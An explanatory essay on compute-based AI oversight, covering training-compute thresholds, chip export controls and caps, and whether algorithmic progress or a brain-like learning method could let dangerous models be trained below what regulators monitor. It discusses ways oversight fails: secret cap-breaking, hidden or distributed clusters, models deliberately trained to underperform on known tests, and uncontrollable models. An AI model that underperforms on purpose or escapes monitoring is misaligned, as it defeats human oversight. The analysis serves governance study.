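# Could Better Algorithms Make Compute-Based AI Oversight Obsolete?

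## What compute-based oversight relies on

Compute-based oversight is the practice of governing artificial intelligence through the computing power used to build and run it. Governments and researchers measure that power, require companies to report it, or restrict sales of the chips that supply it. The European Union and California both have laws of this kind in force, and the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022. Some proposals would ban training any single AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Critics object that the amount a model needs is not constant. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with less, and a much better method might one day produce a dangerous model with too little computing power for any regulator to notice.

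### Counting training compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little as the model processes data. These adjustments require arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The totals are huge, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

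This total is easily confused with computing speed because the abbreviations are nearly the same. Speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is how fast a chip or cluster can work. Training compute is the amount of work done in a finished job, and the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at up to 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and so would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Rules can use either quantity. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations and on clusters above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

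For a whole cluster the count has four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the usual figure for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. Their report has most of what a worked count needs. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Assume 40 per cent utilisation and 70 days of running, which is 6.05 million seconds:

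16,384 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6.05 × 10^6 s × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

(The seconds matter. The annex to the same study writes the duration in hours, and anyone who multiplies hours by a speed per second ends up too low by a factor of 3,600.)

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The close match with the cluster count depends partly on the assumed 40 per cent; at 20 or 60 per cent, the same 70 days would give 2 or 6 × 10^25. According to estimates cited by Erben and colleagues,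 the two methods generally agree to within a factor of two, which is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. After the main training run, or pre-training, developers refine a model in further rounds. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave those rounds out, since they usually used about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest language-model case they knew of. By the following year the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 per cent of the budget for its R1 model to teach it to reason, and Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that feeds directly into the final parameters. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4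 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

Running a finished model, or inference, also takes compute. Each token requires only a forward pass, about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters, so a model has to process three times as many tokens as it saw in training before inference has used as much compute as training. Popular services reach that point. Amazon's cloud business, for example, once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. The legal thresholds don't count this compute, although it can partly substitute for training. A developer can match a stronger model by having a weaker one attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer, which takes more compute per question.

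### Why regulators chose it

Regulators use training compute partly because developers can report it before the model exists. A large training run costs millions of dollars and ties up thousands of chips, so developers plan its compute in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early. Even after training, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, an evaluation can show that a model has an ability far more easily than it can show that the model lacks it.

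Compute-based oversight also relies on the physical nature of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with the other two technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy easily once it is published; the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip can serve only one user at a time, and its owner can shut others out. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, and its industrial building needs permits and a power connection. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. The paper concedes that an operator could conceal a data centre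 underground or inside another facility, and that finding one does not reveal what is running there.

Compute is also hard to fake. For a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model, so a developer cannot train below a compute threshold and keep the same capability. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to underperform on a known test. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which leaves an outside record that regulators could check without seeing the model. However, the link between compute and capability holds only while the architecture and algorithm stay the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that efficiency gains reduce the compute a capability needs, and they class this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is a fair judgement of the developer's motives, but a regulator relying on the threshold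 would still miss a model that fell below it through such progress, just as it would miss a disguised one.

Compute-based oversight relies on a link between compute and what models can do. The evidence for that link comes from scaling laws, the observed patterns in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add compute, data and parameters. Erben and colleagues show data from an earlier study of 231 published language models, in which larger training runs went with lower error. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates imperfectly with error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and advise using it as a first filter to decide which models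 deserve a closer look.

A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms from oversight, because training runs above it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

### Thresholds, export controls and caps

Three kinds of policy draw on these properties, and cheaper training would affect each in its own way.

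Compute thresholds impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. In the European Union, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. If a given capability needs less compute than before, models that would once have exceeded the threshold stay below it. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but the rule then covers more developers and there are more models to assess. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold.

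Export controls restrict access to chips, so they act before anyone trains a model. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the restrictions a year later. The controls are meant to limit a rival's computing capacity, so the gap between the two sides matters most. An efficiency gain that spreads everywhere lets both sides do more with their chips but leaves the ratio between them about the same. A gain that only the restricted country has would narrow the gap. A gain large enough for that country's existing chips to do whatever the controls were meant to prevent would also undermine the controls.

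A compute cap forbids training with more than a given amount of compute, or holding more than a given number of unmonitored chips. No such cap is in force. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for an upper limit above which nobody may develop a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium working on safety. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version built into the hardware, which would limit how many chips can connect to one another. Caps are the most vulnerable of the three to better algorithms, because the limit on compute is itself the safeguard and has to hold for everyone who owns chips, including people who own few. Crossing a threshold, by comparison, starts an evaluation, and other rules can still apply to models below it.

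### When the same compute goes further

Two separate trends make a given capability cheaper over time, and they pull a threshold in different directions.

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. Better price-performance lowers the cost of a training run without changing its FLOP count, so more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold.

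Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute, measured in FLOP, needed to reach a given level of performance on the same hardware. It comes from better model architectures, training procedures and use of data. Over time, it allows developers to train increasingly capable models while staying below a fixed compute threshold.

To put runs from different years on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

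effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose that training methods have become four times as efficient since the reference date. Then:

reference-date method: 2 × 10^25 FLOP × 1 = 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP  
later method: 5 × 10^24 FLOP × 4 = 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP

The two models should perform about equally well, yet only the older one exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adjusting compute for algorithmic progress is like adjusting prices for inflation, in that the result depends on the performance measure and starting year chosen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed method for the calculation. Laws therefore use physical compute, which is easier to verify but becomes a less accurate guide to capability as algorithms improve.

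Frontier developers have also mostly put the compute saved by better algorithms into larger training runs, rather than using less compute. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models rose four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. An algorithmic improvement that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets a large one surpass it.

### Two assumptions

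Compute-based oversight assumes that dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute to create and will continue to.

Some specialised models are already exceptions to the claim about the present. Researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally steers away from toxic molecules, and made it favour them instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a large language model. The revoked US order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. So the assumption is about general-purpose models, and even there refinements after pre-training complicate it. By the estimates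 Heim and Koessler cite, such refinements can add as much capability as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, usually for a small fraction of the cost.

Researchers who have worked closely on compute thresholds do not fully agree on how quickly the link between compute and risk might weaken. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs "tend to occur suddenly rather than incrementally". A gradual decline would give regulators time to revise their thresholds, but after a sudden one, a dangerous model could appear before anyone knew the thresholds were wrong.

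## How falling compute needs would weaken oversight

Even a gradual fall in compute needs would eventually make a fixed compute limit ineffective. Regulators can keep lowering the limit, but at some point the models they want to oversee will need so few ordinary chips that nobody can track them.

### How a compute limit fails

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) works through this process for a strict regime. Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed international restrictions on AI training. Under the regime, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and inspect one another. People could still use existing models.

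A ban on training above a compute limit works only while training a dangerous model takes a large cluster, which inspectors monitor, and any model trained within the limit is safe. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous model needs slightly more. Once better algorithms bring the requirement below 10^26, a developer in a monitored data centre can train that model without breaking any rule. The government can still fix this by lowering the limit, because inspectors already monitor the chips.

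Later the requirement falls so far that a cluster too small for monitoring can do the training. Lowering the limit no longer helps, since nobody is checking those chips. The government would have to monitor smaller clusters too, and these are more numerous and belong to more people. Barnett's end point is a dangerous model that someone can train on a single consumer graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI training runs. Compute-based governance would by then probably be infeasible. (Distributed training, which splits one large run across many small clusters, is a separate threat to monitoring, and it could open the same gap without any fall in total compute.)

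Barnett also rates how hard it would be to reverse each development that could cause governments to lose control. He classes the subversion of monitoring hardware as reversible, the loss of track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. These ratings are his judgements, but the last is easy to defend because a state can confiscate chips but not researchers' knowledge of a training method.

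A single failure of the limit could also be permanent. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone, so the limit has to hold every time. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. That advice is persuasive if one expects catastrophic models fairly soon, but less so if they are decades off, since chip tracking and inspections impose burdens from the first day.

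### How fast the limit erodes

The speed of this process follows from a short formula. If a capability costs C0 in training compute today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C0 / r^t

and the time until it costs some smaller amount C is

t = log(C0 / C) / log(r)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI study, gives an example with r = 3. A model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, because two years of progress at that rate divide the requirement by nine.

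The same calculation can start from a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the figure in California's law. To see what the smaller amounts mean physically, it helps to know what one chip can do in a year. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 s × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

so 10^22 FLOP is a little under a year's work for one high-end GPU. The table gives the number of years until the requirement falls to each level.

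| Compute needed | H100s for a one-year run | Years at r = 3 | Years at r = 6 | Years at r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 8 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^22 FLOP | about 1 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

The rate of 3 comes from a study of models up to 2023. The rate of 60 is the top of the range for 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The rate of 6 is a value between the two.

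The rate matters far more than the starting point. If the dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP, ten times what the table assumes, each figure in the r = 3 column rises by only 2.1 years. Raising r from 3 to 60 takes more than six years off the last row. The table also leaves out cheaper hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, so at r = 3 the cost in dollars falls 3.9-fold a year, and a ten-thousandfold drop takes 6.8 years instead of 8.4.

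There are reasons to doubt that r stays constant. Estimates of it differ by period and method. An improvement may also help large runs more than small ones. Researchers at MIT FutureTech report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the innovations they tested give small gains that do not depend on scale and together add up to less than tenfold, while gains that grow with compute account for most of the past decade's progress. If they are right, someone with eight chips gets much less out of a new method than someone with 8,000, and the lower rows of the table would take longer to reach. A compute cap might also reduce r if it limited experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

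AI could move r in the other direction. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may automate relatively early. The row for 10^25 FLOP is therefore a reasonable short-term projection, while the row for 10^22 is closer to an illustration.

### Who gets new capabilities first

The main reply to the erosion argument is that it considers a fixed level of capability, while the most advanced models keep improving. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of cheaper training, adapting an idea that Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe applied to data efficiency in 2020. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on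 ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, including a large one, buys a better model over time.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who each spend a constant amount on training. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor is the first to train a model good enough to have some new capability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual's model has it, the large investor's models are much more capable.

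In practice, leading developers also increase their spending, which widens the gap. Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 10^25, and methods improve threefold a year for both. After 2.1 years, the smaller developer can match the leader's original model with the same compute it used before. If the leader has meanwhile raised its compute fourfold a year, the low end of recent growth for notable models, it now trains with 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, and its compute advantage has grown from 10-fold to about 180-fold. The leader may also keep its best methods secret.

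This is a good defence of rules aimed at the frontier. Dangerous capabilities would mostly appear first in the largest runs, which a threshold would cover, and governments would have some time before those capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest ways to use that time. Leading developers could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, and governments could require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

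The leaders' head start doesn't help if one fixed level of capability is dangerous enough. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen is as dangerous in the hands of the hundredth developer as in the hands of the first, unless the leaders' better models provide a defence. In biology they may not, and Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They raise a similar worry about models that nobody can control. A careful leader could recognise the problem and decline to deploy such a model, but falling compute needs would still let a less careful developer build it later. Pilz and colleagues accept that compute oversight may be inadequate in these cases, and that governments might have to consider moratoria on particular areas of research.

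The reply is also much weaker for caps than for thresholds, because it relies on leaders being free to train ever larger models, which a cap forbids. Law-abiding developers at the cap still gain from the performance effect, but they can no longer add compute, so anyone below the cap can catch up by adding chips. A developer who secretly breaks the cap may overtake them all, and there would be no stronger lawful model to defend against the one it trains. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect voluntary pauses to work only while few developers have the capability in question.

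Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the danger a rule is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart say that watching those with the most compute may be enough to oversee the highest capabilities at a given time, but that keeping everyone below a given capability requires monitoring an amount of compute that starts large or keeps expanding.

### Cheaper training and total spending

The performance effect protects frontier oversight only if developers use their efficiency gains for bigger training runs. In early 2025 many commentators expected companies to need fewer chips instead, because DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models used, and V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B.

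*Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, disputes the idea that falling compute needs would reduce spending. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years when the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by roughly a factor of three annually. The essay offers two explanations. Better algorithms raise the expected quality of a large training run, which makes it a better investment, and cheaper AI finds more uses, especially where it can replace human work.

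Some defenders of this view invoke the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. The essay rejects the analogy. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency lowers consumption, and nothing in economics says that AI must behave like energy. Whether spending on AI grows as a share of the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI becomes cheaper. As the price of AI falls, its share rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Computers appear to have moved from the first case to the second. US spending on them grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then declined relative to the economy even though computing kept getting cheaper.

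So the economic reply is a forecast that AI is still far from saturating its market, and it could fail as forecasts about computers did. The historical record shows that spending kept growing as efficiency improved, but not that the efficiency gains caused the growth. The effect also depends on the type of gain. DeepSeek's changes to the model's architecture should also help at the largest scales, so they encourage bigger runs, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, mostly widens access.

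Rising spending keeps frontier training runs large, expensive and easy to see. It does not stop someone with a small cluster from reproducing an older capability, and it may make that easier. Barnett notes that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than the share of chips in large data centres, and that number will probably grow as people buy many more chips.

### Whether cheap models catch up

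Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to keep their advantage unless performance reached a ceiling or returns diminished quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns diminish quickly enough. By "meek" models they mean models trained on a small, fixed budget.

Their model starts from a scaling law in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls with training compute C:

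loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. A meek developer spends $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Its effective compute grows by 1.4 a year from better hardware and 2.8 from better algorithms, or 3.92-fold in all. A leading developer starts with the same budget and also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

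gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows from zero to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The gap shrinks even though the leader is using over 300,000 times as much compute as the meek developer by year ten, because both are approaching the same minimum loss and the leader has little room left to improve. The timing is sensitive to the scaling law's exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

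Gundlach and colleagues call the evidence on whether this is happening inconclusive. They compared the best models overall with the best ones priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the two groups' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had converged remarkably. But the price of using a model is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves may have much more room to improve, and in competitive settings a tiny difference in loss could decide who wins.

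Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, a meek model always catches up in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap normally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

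As two models improve, the gap between their success rates on short tasks can shrink while the gap between the longest tasks they can finish grows. Suppose a cheap model makes an error on 1 per cent of the steps in a task and an expensive one on 0.1 per cent, and a task succeeds only if every step does. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90 and 99 per cent of the time. If both become ten times more reliable, their success rates rise to about 99 and 99.9 per cent, and the gap shrinks from nearly nine percentage points to less than one. Meanwhile, the longest task that each can finish half the time grows from about 69 to 690 steps for the cheap model and from about 690 to 6,900 for the expensive one. Someone who needs ten-step tasks done then has little reason to pay for the expensive model, while someone who needs the longest possible tasks done has more reason than before.

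The right oversight measure depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms arise mostly once a model passes a fixed level, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Those capabilities would spread to developers on small budgets. Other dangerous capabilities, such as hitting more targets or adapting to active defenders, have no obvious upper limit, and large developers could stay ahead in them. Export controls can preserve a lasting gap in these capabilities, but they can only delay a rival from reaching a fixed level, because the rival continues to benefit from better hardware and algorithms.

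The delay could still be long. Even when meek models eventually catch up, the gap usually widens first. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only large organisations have the most capable models and regulators can concentrate on those organisations. This window would also let a small group accumulate power. Frontier companies can lengthen it by keeping their methods secret, although Fogelson and colleagues calculate that any steady rate of shared progress, however slow, eventually closes the gap on bounded measures.

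## The theoretical case for a learning method that needs far less compute

The projections above assume that the compute a capability needs falls by a similar factor every year. A new learning method could cut it a hundredfold in one step. Nobody has yet seen this happen in AI, so the argument that it could is theoretical and rests mainly on the human brain. People learn to speak, do science and run companies within a single lifetime. If their brains do this with a modest amount of computation, then a learning algorithm that needs little compute exists, and a developer who found a similar one could train a very capable model well below the EU's and California's compute thresholds.

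### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once or twice a second, for a total of roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it has to run at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

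Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One was to take a part of the brain that artificial systems can already roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain. Another was to calculate an upper limit on the brain's computing from its energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

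Multiplying speed by time gives the computation in a lifetime of learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The table does the same for the ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Compute over 30 years | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 | H100s for a one-year run |
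|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | a thousandth | a ten-thousandth | about 1 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | a tenth | a hundredth | about 80 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | ten times | equal | about 8,000 |

At the middle value, 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would complete a lifetime of computation in 29 days. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, this would cost about $700,000. The same chips could then run about 400 copies of the finished model at human speed, which is one reason even a human-level system could be dangerous.

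The conclusion depends heavily on which row is right. In the top row, one good chip is enough, while in the bottom row, a developer would need a cluster that existing rules already cover. Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. But he found the arguments for lower figures within the mechanistic method stronger than those for higher ones, and he was estimating a sufficient amount of compute, which may be well above the minimum.

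Multiplying speed by time also assumes that learning requires no compute beyond what running does. Brains seem to learn as they work, but today's neural networks don't. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

### Fewer words, more work on each

People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) puts ordinary conversation at about 2.5 words a second. Someone who heard talk at that speed for sixteen hours a day would have heard about 950 million words by the age of 18, which is more than any child actually hears. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 15.6 trillion tokens in training, as its parameter count and training compute imply. Even after allowing for tokens that are only parts of words, that is more than ten thousand times as much.

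The brain learns from far fewer words than Llama but does far more computation on each. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP in the time it takes to hear one word, about 160 times the 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token used to train Llama, so its total over a whole lifetime is only about 40 times below Llama's, rather than ten thousand times. (The brain is also processing sight, sound and touch, which a count of words ignores.) Doing well on tests of learning from little data would therefore not be enough to show that a system needs little compute.

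### A brain-like algorithm on a few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has taken the argument furthest. In 2025 he described a scenario in which a small group finds a new kind of learning algorithm and builds superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) with little compute and almost no warning.

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeated units with broadly similar structure. He regards it as one general learning algorithm that begins in a more or less random state. The human genome is too small to contain much knowledge, and people have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. He thinks language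 models lack this core and that their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what human-level AI would need. He trims Carlsmith's range and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative limit, which is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of a high-end gaming card. He expects training from scratch to take a thousandth of the compute that the largest language models used in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, which is close to the top row of the table and a fiftieth of the middle one.

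That amount would keep ten H100s busy for about two months. Byrnes also suggests that a researcher with a single consumer card might manage in "many months", but at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 2 × 10^22 FLOP takes more than seven years. Finishing in ten months would require a figure about ten times lower, below anything in the table. The discrepancy hardly matters for regulators, because nobody can keep track of every group that owns ten chips. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of people or organisations could train such a system once the method was known. He thinks knowing where the giant data centres are and what runs in them would help governments only a little.

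According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also expects human-level AI to be possible with very little compute, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the requirement orders of magnitude above Byrnes's estimate. Yudkowsky has stressed AI systems that improve their own design as a cause of sudden progress. Byrnes thinks the jump would come even without that, because anyone who understood the core algorithm could quickly give it more neurons and speed and run many copies.

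These claims depend on the algorithm being as simple, and needing as little compute, as Byrnes believes. His compute estimate rests on his own reading of how the brain computes, which neuroscientists have not settled. He also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but the compute argument doesn't depend on this, because a method that needs far less compute could exist even if they do.

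### What evolution contributed

Many critics reply that counting only the compute a human brain uses in one lifetime leaves out most of the training. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer starting from nothing might need compute to replicate that process too.

Cotra's forecast shows how much this could matter. She estimated the compute needed to train a model that, with many copies running, would affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP worked out above. She raised this to a median of 10^27 because she doubted that the methods of 2020 were as efficient as a brain, and to 10^28 after ruling out some of the lower values. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system among our ancestors since the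 first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, with the average computing power of a nematode worm. The result is about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times the lifetime count.

She gave only 5 per cent of the weight to the lifetime anchor and 10 per cent to the evolution anchor. She gave most of the weight to estimates based on scaling up ordinary neural networks to the size of a brain, with medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The evolution figure is disputed. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of it and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

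For oversight, though, the main point is that evolution's computation went into finding the brain's design. A child inherits that design and learns without repeating the search. Similarly, a developer who had a brain-like algorithm would need only enough compute for the training run, however much had been used to find the algorithm. So the evolutionary argument is mostly about how hard the algorithm would be to discover. It would count against low-compute training only if evolution had passed on so much detailed knowledge that training would have to supply it as well.

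The size of the human genome suggests that evolution didn't give the brain most of its knowledge in advance. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, including the instructions for every other organ, and the largest openly available AI models are more than a thousand times bigger. But a short design can still be very hard to find, just as a password of a few bytes can take years to guess.

Cotra looked for signs that researchers were close to finding a learning method that needs far less compute. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. She calculated that if the cost of training a good learner depended on the size of the genome, it would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020 to teach a model with about a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain how to learn new video games. Various attempts had failed, which she took as substantial evidence against that idea. The failures are evidence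 that the methods of 2020 could not search efficiently through compact designs, but later methods might be able to.

Cotra also doubted the lifetime anchor because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with only about ten times less compute than the lifetime count. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, a developer would probably have been close to transformative AI already. But she was explicitly estimating what training would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, so these doubts are also little help in estimating what a method invented later might take. Epoch AI reports that she expected the forecast to understate the chances of transformative AI in later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

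According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky argued that the right comparison for training falls between evolution, in which blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood. That is sensible, but the range spans 17 orders of magnitude, and the EU's and California's thresholds are both near its lower end.

### Physical limits on cheap training

Other objections directly challenge the idea that training could need so little compute. One is that the brain may already be near the limits of efficiency. *Brain Efficiency* uses a simple physical model to estimate the energy that computation and wiring require, and argues that the brain uses close to the minimum. If so, an algorithm is unlikely to do the same work with thousands of times less hardware, which would count against the most extreme scenarios. Compute thresholds would still be undermined, because a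 method that matched the brain would need only about 10^24 FLOP. The argument may even support low estimates of the brain's computation, because a brain with little energy available per signal can't do much hidden computation.

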